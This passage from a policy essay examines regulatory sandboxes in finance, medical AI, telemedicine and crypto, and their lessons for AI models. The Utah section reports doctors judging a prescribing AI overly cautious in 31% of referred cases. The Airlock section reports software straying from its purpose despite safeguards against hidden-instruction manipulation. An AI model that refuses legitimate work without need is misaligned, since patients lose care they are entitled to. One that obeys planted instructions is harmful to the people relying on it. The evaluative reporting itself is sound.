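Two years later, the office of the UN Secretary-General's Special Advocate for Inclusive Finance (UNSGSA) and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF) published a wider review, *Early Lessons on Regulatory Innovations to Enable Inclusive FinTech* (2019), for which they interviewed 40 regulators. They concluded that regulators can answer most of the questions raised in sandbox applications without a live test.

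Their main example is Singapore, where the central bank gave guidance to 140 organisations in connection with its sandbox. Forty of them applied, but about 30 of those later withdrew or went ahead without needing the sandbox, leaving roughly ten. The sandbox may have prompted the other 130 to approach the regulator, but an innovation office could also have attracted many of them.

Innovation offices reach more firms. UNSGSA and CCAF counted around 100 firms that sandboxes had supported worldwide, while the joint innovation hub of the two Dutch financial regulators alone had answered questions from about 600. The two figures measure different things, since a sandbox firm gets months of attention and a hub may only answer a question.

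Almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed said they had significantly underestimated the resources a sandbox would need. One developing country had spent 18 months on design alone, including about six days each from 10 to 15 senior managers. One regulator in a rich country had the equivalent of ten full-time staff on its sandbox, while another had a single employee and achieved little. UNSGSA and CCAF also estimated, from anecdotal evidence, that around a quarter of regulators had launched a sandbox without first checking whether it was feasible or whether firms wanted it. Some may have done so mainly to keep up with other countries.

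These findings rest on what regulators told interviewers about programmes that were often only a year or two old. They are most convincing on cost, because regulators had little reason to exaggerate their own mistakes. They are less informative about the minority of questions that needed a live test, and those may have been the hardest.

### What volunteers can show

Allen objects that volunteers are an unrepresentative sample, but regulators also choose among the firms that apply, often without established criteria. Fewer than a third of the FCA's first-year applicants went on to test, and start-ups were the most common participants. Around 70% of applications still come from firms no more than two years old.

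A few dozen eager start-ups cannot show how often a product will harm people across a whole market, or how a firm that dislikes regulators will behave. They are better at showing whether a rule is workable. If a well-prepared firm with its own case officer cannot meet a requirement, less prepared firms probably cannot either, and the would-be insurers in the FCA's first year are a good example. But a volunteer's success with a rule is weak evidence that everyone else will manage.

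The best reply to Allen is a test the FCA ran in 2026. The UK was preparing to regulate companies that issue stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold a steady value, usually by tracking a currency such as the pound. After consulting on its proposed rules, the FCA invited companies to try them out in the sandbox. It received 20 applications, chose four firms, and planned to begin testing in the first quarter of 2026. It published its final rules on 30 June, according to A&O Shearman's *Final rules for new UK crypto regime* (2026).

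In most of the FCA's earlier tests, firms chose which products to bring, and the FCA learned whatever those products happened to reveal. UNSGSA and CCAF had doubted whether a sandbox driven by applicants was the best way to inform new rules. For the stablecoin cohort, the FCA chose the question, and its draft rules were tested by the kind of firms that would have to follow them. Unrepresentative volunteers are still a problem, but a smaller one when the purpose is to find out whether a specific requirement works in practice. The FCA wrote in its policy statement that the cohort "let us test how practical the policy is".

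Some of Allen's points still stand despite the cohort. The four issuers wanted to do business in the UK and had an interest in lighter requirements. Neither customers nor foreign issuers who might prefer to avoid the regime were testing anything. The FCA credits the cohort and the written responses to its consultation together, so it is hard to tell what the cohort added. At most six months passed between the start of testing and the final rules. Those rules take effect on 25 October 2027, according to Payment Expert's *FCA sets final crypto rules, Bank takes systemic stablecoins* (2026), and until then nobody can check how well the cohort predicted their effects.

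### Medical AI in the Airlock

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs a sandbox for AI medical devices called the AI Airlock. It is a closer parallel to a sandbox for AI models because several of the products contain the kind of language model that powers chatbots. The pilot ran from spring 2024 to March 2025. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), 40 companies applied, five entered and four finished.

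The tests took place in three settings. In simulation workshops, regulators, clinicians, lawyers and technical experts discussed a product and the rules that might apply to it. In virtual tests, developers ran the software with prepared questions or data. In real-world tests, the AI ran alongside ordinary hospital care on anonymised patient data, but doctors did not use its output to make decisions about patients.

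Each company studied one regulatory problem:

- Philips looked at whether developers can use artificial data as evidence that a product works. It used a language model to generate 4,000 synthetic radiology reports, and tried using a language model to grade them as well. The MHRA warned that one model's errors might reinforce the other's. There was also an overlap in the data, because the hospital records behind the test had been part of the training data of one of the models involved.
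- AutoMedica tested a way to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Its product looks up passages in official clinical guidelines and answers from them. It produced no hallucinations on 436 medical questions, compared with 23 from a baseline model without the lookup.
- OncoFlow, whose software extracts information from cancer patients' records and matches it to treatment guidelines, tested ways of explaining the AI's suggestions to clinicians. When the software failed to find the right guideline, it risked making confident suggestions without support, and the developers had it flag uncertain cases for a person to review.
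- Newton's Tree monitored how staff at two hospital sites used an AI product, covering 180 reports. At one site it found signs that clinicians relied on the AI too heavily, with tiredness and time pressure among the causes.

The companies ran these tests themselves. The MHRA's team had no access to the test datasets and did not review the companies' technical files, some of which did not exist yet. The agency considered this appropriate because it was looking for gaps in regulation, not deciding whether any product met the legal standard. That is reasonable, but it means the MHRA did not verify the AutoMedica result. A sandbox that had to decide whether a model was safe enough to publish could not work this way. The regulator, or someone independent of the developer, would need to run the tests or at least check the data.

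Carl Macrae of the University of Nottingham led an independent evaluation, which drew on observation, documents and interviews with 25 people involved. Participants found the programme open and collaborative, and companies said it had improved their own safety testing. Some of the benefits they described, such as a higher public profile and greater legitimacy, resemble the stamp of approval in the financial studies. Many participants felt the pilot was too short to address the problems fully, and participants agreed that they wanted it to provide practical, public guidance. The evaluators noted a tension between giving companies constructive help and staying independent of them, which is similar to Allen's worry about capture. One interviewee thought an expert committee had helped by acting as a firewall between the interviewee's organisation and the companies.

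The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and took seven products from 51 applications. They included software that writes up medical consultations, an AI system to support weight loss, a tool that summarises hospital records when patients go home, and several products for diagnosing disease. Four of the seven took part only in simulation. The companies again produced their own case studies.

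The most instructive test involved TORTUS, the software that writes up consultations. Its developer compared safeguards in a virtual environment with the same safeguards in real clinical use. A safeguard that removes invented content worked well in both. Another, meant to stop people manipulating the software with hidden instructions, kept it within its proper role in the virtual test but had no significant effect in practice, because real clinicians were not trying to manipulate it. The software still strayed outside its intended purpose in about 20% of real notes with safeguards active, compared with about 39% without them. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) concludes that manufacturers should design tests around realistic use and plan from the start to monitor products after sale. Such monitoring is much harder for an open-weight model.

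Workshop participants gave weight to disclaimers and the wording of the manufacturer's claims when asked in general terms what makes software a medical device. When the same people looked at specific products, they relied far more on what each product did and how patients or clinicians would use it. This supports examining real products in detail, but the finding came from a workshop and did not depend on relaxing any rule.

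The research agency Woodnewton evaluated the second phase. It found strong satisfaction and clear signs that the MHRA's staff had become more capable. Some participants, however, thought the workshops were too theoretical or dominated by regulatory experts. Technical experts wanted 6 to 12 months for testing, but the whole engagement lasted six months. The most consistent concern was again that the programme needed to produce clearer guidance and policy changes.

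The MHRA has not yet met that demand. The second phase ended with recommendations, including statutory provisions and guidance for "predetermined change control plans", in which a manufacturer agrees in advance which updates it may make to an AI device without a fresh assessment. In a July 2026 update to its report, the MHRA described turning the Airlock's findings into lasting regulatory change as one of the defining challenges of the third phase, which has government funding for three years. New legal duties to monitor devices after sale came into force around the time of the pilot, but they did not result from the Airlock. The regulations dated from 2024, and the Airlock's workshop used them as its starting point.

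### The FDA's Pre-Cert pilot

In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) launched a more radical pilot, called Pre-Cert, to find out whether it could assess the company as well as the product. The agency regulates medical software under a framework that Congress created in 1976 for products that changed much more slowly. Under Pre-Cert, a company with a proven record of building and monitoring good software would face a shorter review for each new device.

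The FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) describes two kinds of test. In the first, staff took past applications and replaced some of the usual documents with an appraisal of the company. In the second, they prepared mock files for new applications and compared the results with an ordinary review. Every real application still went through the normal process, so the pilot did not make it easier for any device to reach the market.

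Existing law constrained the pilot at almost every step. The FDA limited it to nine companies because a federal agency generally needs approval from the White House budget office before it asks ten or more the same questions. It could formally apply the new approach only to devices on the De Novo legal route, and few products qualified. Any special conditions it set for a participant's device would also have applied to equivalent devices from other manufacturers, so the agency could not keep the experiment small. It also could not require participants to provide anything beyond what existing law required. The companies volunteered a lot of extra information, but it was hard to combine into a consistent method.

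The FDA still learned that reviewers could work with either a brief statement that a company had passed its appraisal or a full report, but that a medium-length summary raised more questions than it answered. More importantly, it found that company appraisals could not replace checks of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. Likewise, an AI developer's good record is useful information, but it probably cannot replace testing the particular model the developer wants to release.

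The FDA concluded in 2022 that its Pre-Cert plan was not practical under current law and that a new approach would need legislation. This is hard to count as a discovery, because at least one expert had warned the agency early on that it lacked the authority, according to RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*.

### Naming a rule that changed

A simple test of whether a regulator learned from a sandbox is whether it changed a rule as a result. The clearest example is from Malaysia. According to UNSGSA and CCAF, Malaysian law used to require financial firms to check a new customer's identity in person, which made it hard to open accounts online, particularly in rural areas. The central bank let WorldRemit, a British money-transfer company, check identities remotely in its sandbox. Customers liked the service, and the bank was satisfied that the checks worked. It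 then amended its rules to let remittance providers verify customers with selfies and other remote methods.

This case also meets Nabil's standard that reform should apply to every firm in the same position, since the new rule covered remittance providers in general. In Canada, by contrast, crypto platforms kept their own regulatory relief after they had nominally left the sandbox.

The FCA's stablecoin rules are a weaker example, because the cohort was one of several influences on them. The FCA's first-year review, the AI Airlock and Pre-Cert provide no example, although the Airlock may still provide one.

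This test faces two objections. First, a sandbox can succeed without changing any rules. Singapore's central bank designed its sandbox to test whether particular rules should change, so evidence for keeping a rule is as useful to it as evidence for changing it. A fairer test would also count rules that a regulator examined and deliberately kept, provided it published its reasons. Second, a regulator can change rules without a sandbox, so a rule change does not prove that the sandbox was needed. The Dutch markets regulator revised its interpretation of some rules and clarified others after talking to firms through its innovation hub. To show that a live test was necessary, a regulator would have to explain what it learned from the test that the firm could not have told it. Malaysia's central bank could reasonably make this case, since it could watch how the remote checks worked with Malaysian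 customers.

Malaysia's central bank and the FCA also had an advantage over the FDA because they could rewrite the rules they were testing. The MHRA is in between, since it can issue guidance on its own but needs legislation for the statutory provisions it recommends for change control plans. A sandbox for open models would also test a rule that somebody still had to write. The nearest precedent is the stablecoin cohort, which worked as it did because the FCA already had the power to make the final rules. An agency with no authority over publication would be in the FDA's position, and could learn a great deal from a sandbox without being able to act on it.

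## Were customers and patients harmed?

Evaluations of sandboxes rarely count harm. The British studies mostly counted money raised, tests completed and firms that survived. A customer who lost money in a test would not show up in those numbers. Complaints are a better guide, but they are hard to interpret unless the regulator also publishes how many people used the product, and some people who lose money never find out why. When a regulator reports no incidents, the product may have been safe, or the test may have been too small or the reporting too weak to reveal a problem.

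Health regulators have produced more evidence. The first hospital tests in the MHRA's AI Airlock carried little risk because doctors did not act on the AI's output, but sandboxes in Singapore and Utah let companies treat real patients.

### Safeguards in financial tests

Financial regulators protect test customers mainly with caps, disclosure, compensation and capital requirements. Australia's caps are A$10,000 per retail client and A$5 million overall, so a firm whose clients all invested the maximum could take only 500. Those 500 people could still suffer painful losses, but the regulator knows the worst case in advance.

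Customers who are told that they are taking part in a test can refuse, but disclosure doesn't make the product safer for those who accept, and it fails if they misunderstand the risk. Compensation repays customers after a loss, but only if they can show the loss and the firm still has money. Capital requirements help ensure that the firm can pay, which is why the FCA made the firm that guaranteed house sales hold extra funds.

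Little evidence shows how these safeguards perform when a product goes badly wrong. The only exit plan a firm is known to have used in the FCA sandbox's first year ended a test with too few customers, which is the easiest kind to wind down. To find out whether consent or compensation protects people better, the FCA would have to apply each to similar products and compare the losses, instead of choosing between them case by case.

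All four safeguards suit financial losses, which a firm can repay. They suit medical harm less well, because no payment reverses a stroke.

### A telemedicine provider after the sandbox

In April 2018, Singapore's Ministry of Health opened a sandbox for telemedicine, in which doctors consult patients remotely. The ministry said it wanted companies to develop new services in a safe and controlled environment (*MOH Launches First Regulatory Sandbox to Support Development of Telemedicine*, 2018). The law on private clinics did not yet cover telemedicine (Conventus Law, 2018), so the sandbox added supervision that law did not provide.

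On 7 September 2018, MaNaDr and three others joined the telemedicine sandbox run by Singapore's Ministry of Health, according to Baker McKenzie's *More Medical Service Providers Join the Ministry of Health's Telemedicine Sandbox* (2018). Eleven providers took part in total, according to Global Compliance News. The ministry used the sandbox to work out with the industry how telemedicine providers should run and govern their services. Sidley's *Singapore to License Telemedicine Service Providers From 2022* (2021) reports that the ministry closed the sandbox in February 2021 because it considered its purposes fulfilled.

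A voluntary list replaced the sandbox. Providers joined by declaring that they met the ministry's measures, and close to 500 had done so by 22 February 2021, according to the Singapore Ministry of Health's *Voluntary Listing of Direct Telemedicine Service Providers*. This means almost none of them had been in the sandbox. Licensing under a new Healthcare Services Act followed.

In October 2024 Singapore's Ministry of Health told MaNaDr Clinic that it intended to revoke the clinic's licence. It also referred 41 of the clinic's doctors to the Singapore Medical Council for possible misconduct, according to *Regulatory Action Against MaNaDr Clinic and Doctors Involved In Potential Professional Misconduct* (2024). Investigators had found more than 100,000 video consultations in a single month that lasted a minute or less, according to MustShareNews' *MaNaDr Clinic on Beach Road has licence revoked*.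 The shortest took one second. The ministry concluded that the clinic had "an entrenched culture of disregard" for ethical and clinical standards. After hearing the clinic's defence, the ministry revoked the licence on 20 December, barring the clinic from treating patients on its premises, in their homes or online, according to the ministry's *Revocation of MaNaDr Clinic Pte Ltd's Licence to Provide Outpatient Medical Services* (2024).

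A provider that had taken part in the sandbox later lost its licence for unsafe practice. The findings describe consultations too short for a doctor to assess anyone properly, but they do not include the number of patients injured.

The MaNaDr case shows that a firm's place in a sandbox is poor evidence of how it will behave six years later. It does not prove that the sandbox missed something in 2018. MaNaDr may have met the sandbox's standards then and fallen below them as it grew, and a small supervised trial could hardly have shown how its doctors would behave when the clinic was handling thousands of calls a day. One company out of eleven also does not show that former participants behave worse than other providers, because that would require knowing the rate of enforcement among the hundreds of firms that never took part. The ministry could act in 2024 because by then it had a permanent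 licensing system and could revoke the company's licence.

### Doctronic's prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's sandbox is the first to let AI renew prescriptions. Doctronic, a health technology company, launched its service there in January 2026 under an agreement with the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. After a patient proves their identity online, a chatbot asks about their medicines and medical history and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It then sends a renewal to a local pharmacy or passes the patient to one of the company's doctors, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The list of eligible drugs had about 190 entries at launch. The AI may not start a new treatment, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

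The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes the state's plan to reduce doctors' involvement in three phases. In the first phase, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. In the second, a doctor reviews each renewal soon after the AI issues it. In the third, doctors check only a random sample.

Doctronic originally had to process 250 prescriptions before it could ask to leave the first phase. With about 190 drugs on the list, that averaged fewer than two renewals per drug, too few to reveal a problem with any one medicine. Each group of medicines now has to reach 250 prescriptions separately, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, and the office must still approve the move.

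Utah has published two sets of results. After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at worst in cases where its doctors disagreed with the AI. Outside testers who tried to manipulate the system found potential weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of patient outcomes for later phases.

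The first five months of data, published in May, mostly cover how often doctors agreed with the AI. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the other 9% they wanted more information, and a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97% of cases at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate. Doctors also thought the AI was overly cautious in 31% of the cases it sent to them. The state welcomed that caution and said it was in no hurry to reduce it, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

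The 97% agreement rate is biased in the system's favor because the second doctor reviewed only cases that the first had questioned, which could raise the rate but never lower it. A second doctor might have questioned some of the renewals that the first approved. Even at 97%, about one recommended renewal in 33 satisfied neither doctor on the information available. Doctors caught those cases because the pilot was in its first phase. In the third phase, most of them would go straight to a pharmacy. Many would probably do no harm, since the doctors wanted more information and had not found the drug dangerous.

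The reviewing doctors also worked for Doctronic. They saw the AI's recommendation first, which could have influenced them, as seems to have happened with some clinicians at one of the Airlock's hospital sites. The office has ordered an independent review. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, the office's presentation to the medical board, reports that doctors agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That is a sensible standard for a routine task, but two doctors can agree and both be wrong. To learn whether patients were harmed, the state would have to track their side effects and hospital visits.

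Doctors outside the programme had already objected. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote on 20 April that it had heard of the agreement only after the fact, and 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. Alan Smith, a family physician who heads the board, told reporters that patients' conditions often change within six months. Blood thinners, which were on the list, can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. Officials refused to suspend the pilot because a doctor was still checking every renewal. They have since set up a working group with the board, and two drugs have come off the list: butalbital, a sedative used in headache medicines, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. The state had reported no serious incident, so doctors' warnings seem to have prompted the change. Boards and doctors outside a sandbox can therefore act as a safeguard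 too, although nobody consulted this board before the launch.

### Nolla Health's staged oversight

Nolla Health's pilot goes further because its AI issues initial prescriptions. Adults in Utah submit medical details and photographs of their face through an app, and the AI chooses among approved creams and gels for acne. It cannot prescribe pills, and the system blocks pregnant patients and severe cases or refers them elsewhere. The service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

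A doctor must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the next stage, which runs to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions on its own and a doctor reviews them afterwards each day. After that, doctors check a sample once a week, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The office describes these pilots differently. It says two independent doctors must approve each prescription in the first stage, and the second stage can begin only after at least 95% agreement with no missed exclusions. Reviews are then weekly, followed by monthly audits of at least 10% of prescriptions.

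The difference matters because the timing of a review determines how many people an error can affect. Suppose the AI chooses the wrong treatment for one patient in 200. If doctors review every case the next day, they should find the first mistake within a day. If they check a random 10%, the first mistake will appear in their sample after 2,000 prescriptions on average, and by then about ten patients will have received the wrong treatment. That may be acceptable for a mild acne cream, but it would not be for heart medicine.

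The pilot runs until 5 October 2027, so it is too early to judge it by its results. At launch, the company cited earlier real-world cases in which clinicians had agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations. The company produced that figure, which measures agreement, as Doctronic's does.

Nolla must report any severe event to the state within 24 hours, and every prescription then goes back to a doctor for approval. This safeguard depends on the company running the AI itself, which lets it change how the system works for all its patients at once.

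### What a clean test can rule out

Even if none of the first 500 patients is harmed, the product may not be safe, because 500 patients are too few to reveal a rare harm.

If a product harms a fraction *p* of its users, and harm to one user does not depend on harm to another, the chance that all *n* users escape harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A test in which no one is harmed does not determine *p* exactly, but it makes large values implausible. Statisticians usually rule out any rate that would produce such a result less than 5% of the time. The highest remaining rate satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, this rate is about 3/*n*.

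For 500 patients, that is 0.6%, or 1 in 167. The table applies the formula to tests of several sizes, including the stages of the Utah pilots. Legion Health, another company renewing prescriptions there, has doctors check its first 250 requests in advance and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

| Users with no harm recorded | Highest rate still plausible | People harmed per million users at that rate |
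|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla's first stage) | 1 in 33 | 30,000 |
| 250 (one Doctronic medicine group) | 1 in 83 | 12,000 |
| 500 (end of Nolla's second stage) | 1 in 167 | 6,000 |
| 1,000 (Legion's second stage) | 1 in 333 | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be zero. But a fairly dangerous product will often pass a small test. If a treatment seriously harms one patient in 1,000, a test on 500 people has about a 61% chance of finding no serious harm. The same treatment given to a million people would seriously harm about 1,000.

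The formula also assumes that every harm is reported. If only one harmed patient in ten is reported, the 500-patient test provides no more evidence than a perfectly monitored test on 50 people, and a harm rate of about 1 in 17 remains plausible. Underreporting is likely where harm appears slowly or looks like the disease itself.

It also assumes that users are independent of one another. Doctronic's co-founder, Matt Pavelle, has said that many patients come back for second and third prescriptions, so 250 renewals may involve far fewer than 250 people. A faulty software update can also affect every user on the same day.

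Finally, the result applies only to the kind of people who took part. Nolla's pilot excludes children and anyone with severe acne, so it cannot show how the AI would treat them. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, warns about "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes an AI tool after a customer or regulator has accepted it and faces less scrutiny than it did at first.

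A regulator could learn more by combining test results. Utah told its medical board that it had about 40 new proposals to evaluate. If each enrolled 500 patients and recorded harm in the same way, the state would have data on 20,000 people, and finding no harm would suggest an average rate below about 1 in 6,700. That average could still mask one dangerous product among 39 safe ones, but the state would be much more likely to notice a weakness that several products shared, for example because they relied on the same underlying model.

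### Who bears the risk

Critics of sandboxes object that customers bear the risk of a test while the company gets most of the benefit. Allen and Public Citizen make this argument about finance, and doctors have made it about Utah. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks Utah should have demanded data on prescription renewals before launch, and says the state was mostly taking the company's word. The only publication about Doctronic's technology at that point was a paper by its own scientists, which tested diagnosis rather than renewals and found that the AI matched human doctors 80% of the time.

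Mello (2026), in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, credited the pilot with meaningful safeguards but found the contract unclear on Doctronic's responsibility for errors that injure people. The American College of Physicians wants clear lines of responsibility and strong oversight in place before the state reduces physicians' involvement. The office has since had the terms clarified. Its rules now specify that patients keep their right to sue for malpractice, that every prescription carries a licensed doctor's name, and that companies must carry insurance against claims or set aside money to cover them. These terms help injured patients get compensation, but patients may still find it hard to prove that an AI's decision caused their illness.

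Federal protection is uncertain too. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, points out that Utah can waive only its own rules, and asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission. The FDA told reporters in July that it had not authorised any AI chatbot, so patients who assume a federal agency has checked the system may be mistaken.

Supporters reply that patients also come to harm without sandboxes. Doctors often renew prescriptions with limited information, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares Doctronic's lack of access to patients' full medical records with that practice. Pavelle says that 125,000 people in the United States die preventable deaths each year because they don't take their medicines, and attributes about 30% of the problem to obstacles to getting prescriptions, including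 cost. If AI renewals kept more people on their medication, the gain could easily outweigh the harm from a few errors. But the state has not yet measured whether they do, and Pavelle has a commercial interest in the answer.

This reply is strongest where the risky activity would go ahead without the sandbox. Singapore's clinic law did not cover telemedicine in 2018, so companies could already offer it, and the sandbox added some supervision. Utah law reserved prescribing for licensed professionals, so without the sandbox no AI would have renewed prescriptions on its own. Patients there gained convenience and perhaps better access to medicine, but they also took on a risk the law had protected them from.

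Publishing model weights is closer to the Singapore case, because developers can mostly do it already without permission. A sandbox that checked models before publication would add protection, even if it missed some dangers. But the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy is more reluctant to allow a test when a mistake could cause damage that is more serious and harder to reverse, which would count against using publication itself as the test.

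## Did sandboxes become a way around the rules?

A sandbox can fail without harming anyone if the relief it grants spreads beyond the test. Canada's securities regulators began authorising crypto trading platforms through a sandbox in 2020, and the largest platforms still operate under special exemptions. This is the clearest known case of temporary relief becoming lasting. There is much less evidence on whether firms seek out lenient regulators or whether outsiders mistake admission to a sandbox for approval.

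### How Canada's crypto platforms stayed exempt

Crypto trading platforms let customers buy and sell digital currencies, and usually hold the coins for them. After QuadrigaCX, a Canadian platform, collapsed in 2019, regulators decided that securities law probably covered any platform that held its customers' assets, Investment Executive reported. They treated a customer's contract with the platform as a security, but not Bitcoin itself, according to The Logic's *OSC announces crackdown on unregistered cryptocurrency trading platforms*. Canada has no national securities regulator, so the provinces and territories coordinated their response through a joint body, the Canadian Securities Administrators (CSA).

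Securities law suited the platforms badly. Anyone who sells securities to the public normally has to file a prospectus, a detailed document about the issuer and the risks, but Bitcoin has no issuer to write one. In *Sandbox Fictions* (2025), Douglas Sarro, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, points out that platforms had a reason to enter the sandbox only because the ordinary rules prohibited so much of what they did.

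Wealthsimple, an online investment company, received the first exemption for a crypto platform on 7 August 2020. Regulators excused it from filing a prospectus, delivering audited accounts, reporting derivatives trades, and checking whether each trade suited the customer. In return, they limited what it could sell and required a separate custodian to hold the coins, according to Stikeman Elliott's *Wealthsimple Digital Assets Inc. Becomes Canada's First Registered Crypto Asset Platform* (2020). Wealthsimple also had to send regulators anonymised account data to help them write permanent rules. The exemption would end after 24 months, or sooner if Wealthsimple moved the platform to its affiliate, a fully registered investment dealer.

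Wealthsimple merged the two businesses on 1 January 2024, but the relief continued. The regulators had issued new orders in 2021 and June 2023, and they issued another for the merged company in December 2023. They later extended the relief again (FCNB, *In the Matter of Wealthsimple Investments Inc*, 2025). The test was supposed to last two years, but the latest order expires in December 2029, more than nine years after the test began.

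| | August 2020 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Coins on offer | Bitcoin and Ether | Any that are not securities or derivatives, plus stablecoins that meet set conditions |
| Moving coins on or off the platform | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Yearly limit per customer | C$30,000 | C$30,000 or C$100,000, depending on the customer's category; no limit for the top category or for residents of five provinces |
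| Exemptions | Prospectus, audited accounts, trade reporting, suitability checks | Prospectus and trade reporting |
| Length | Up to 24 months | Four years |

The exemptions became fewer, as they should when a firm leaves a sandbox, but the business they covered grew much larger. Some of the rules that remain relaxed matter to customers. Wealthsimple, for example, has to tell them that certain statutory rights do not apply to the document describing each coin.

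Other firms followed a similar pattern to Wealthsimple. Newton, another platform, received relief in August 2022, had it varied and extended in March 2024, and applied again when that extension was due to expire a year later, according to the Ontario Securities Commission's *Newton Crypto Ltd*. Outside crypto, AngelList, a website that connects start-ups with investors, received its first decision in October 2016 and its third amendment in January 2023. The regulators' own list, the Canadian Securities Administrators' *Former CSA Regulatory Sandbox / Crypto Asset Trading Platform Decisions*, includes AngelList among the firms in the "former" sandbox.

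When Sarro wrote in early 2025, 19 platforms were operating under individual waivers. The regulators granted these under their existing power to exempt firms from rules, not a special sandbox power, and could keep using that power after a firm had nominally left the sandbox. The terms sometimes differed between platforms without public explanation. They also did not always match what regulators allowed. In 2023 and 2024, regulators tolerated stablecoin trading after suggesting publicly that the waivers did not allow it.

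### Regulators who acted late

The waivers did protect customers against the danger QuadrigaCX had exposed, that a platform's managers might steal or lose customers' assets. Under the standard terms, a platform must keep at least 80% of its customers' coins, by value, with an outside custodian, according to Mondaq's *Crypto Custody Compliance*. Sarro credits the regulators with reducing this risk, the most serious that platforms posed.

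Canadian regulators did worse with unfamiliar risks. A sandbox should let regulators see problems early because they are watching the firms closely. Sarro found that Canadian regulators tended to act only when a risk resembled one they knew from the ordinary securities business, or after it had done enough damage to draw public attention to their inaction. The timing of their February 2023 tightening fits this account. They demanded new commitments from platforms on keeping customers' assets separate and on leverage (trading with borrowed money) after a series of platforms had become insolvent in 2022, according to FXStreet's *New Canadian rules for crypto trading platforms leave little room for stablecoins* (2023). The largest of those failures was FTX, an exchange based outside Canada.

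Sarro therefore concludes, in a passage Allen quotes, that the Canadian record lends "at least some weight" to the worry that sandboxes put innovators ahead of consumers. The evidence doesn't support a stronger conclusion. Regulators without a sandbox were also slow to see the problems at FTX, so the Canadian regulators' lateness may have had more to do with crypto than with sandboxes.

### Whether it was a loophole

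Judged by how long it has lasted, the sandbox became a way around the rules. Regulators had enough data to write a general rule years ago, but the relief is still in effect. The sandbox also grew well beyond the scale a test would need.

Each exemption still came with a long list of conditions, and many platforms had previously operated with no securities regulator supervising them. In 2021 the Ontario regulator announced a crackdown on unregistered platforms, while 10 to 20 others were going through the sandbox. By offering workable terms and threatening enforcement, regulators brought in an industry that might otherwise have stayed unsupervised. Wealthsimple's customers today are probably better protected than customers of unregistered platforms were in 2019, but less protected than the ordinary law intended.

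Not all the firms want the arrangement to last, either. Eric Richmond, who runs Coinbase's Canadian business, told a reporter that exemption orders make compliance very expensive and force regulators to repeat the same work for each platform. He wants Canada to turn its existing terms into general law (Scott, 2026, *Coinbase Canada's Eric Richmond thinks "all-encompassing" crypto regulation could lighten the load*). A company using the exemptions simply to escape the rules would have less reason to ask for this.

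The relief lasted mainly because nobody finished the rules meant to replace it. The regulators consulted on a framework for platforms in 2019 and published guidance in 2021. The Canadian Investment Regulatory Organization (CIRO), which supervises investment dealers, does not expect most platforms to be registered with it until about April 2028, according to its *Proposed Crypto Trading Platform Regulation Fee Model* (2026). CIRO's new framework for holding customers' coins is also interim. The federal government published draft stablecoin rules only in October 2026, in Canada Gazette's *Stablecoin Regulations* (2026).

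### Did firms shop for the easiest regulator?

Allen (2019), in *Sandbox Boundaries*, was most concerned about arbitrage between jurisdictions, and predicted that countries competing for financial technology firms would push their sandboxes towards further deregulation. Firms would choose the place with the lightest rules, and other places would cut their own rules to keep them. A strict regulator might also give up, because products sold online from elsewhere could harm its consumers anyway, and looser rules would at least keep jobs in the country. Allen calls this a race to the bottom. There is a precedent in American banking, where banks have been able to choose between a national and a state charter since the 1860s, and the national regulator has often overridden states that wanted stronger consumer protection.

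Arizona opened the first state sandbox in March 2018, which looked like the start of such a race, but only six firms had joined by mid-2019. Allen explains the low number by drawing on work by another law professor, Elizabeth Pollman. Arizona could offer relief only for customers who lived there, so companies gained very little by moving to the state. Founders also prefer to live in certain places, and they need skilled staff nearby. Allen concluded that the sandbox was too small to do much damage to consumer protection.

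A federal sandbox could have opened a wider way around the rules. In December 2018 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces federal consumer finance law, proposed protecting firms for two years from state and federal enforcement and from private lawsuits. Trade associations could apply as well as individual firms. If the protection had held, a single application in Washington would have let a firm avoid the consumer law of every state. Twenty-two state attorneys general and the association of state bank supervisors objected that the bureau had no power to grant it. Allen expected the legal doubt to put firms off.

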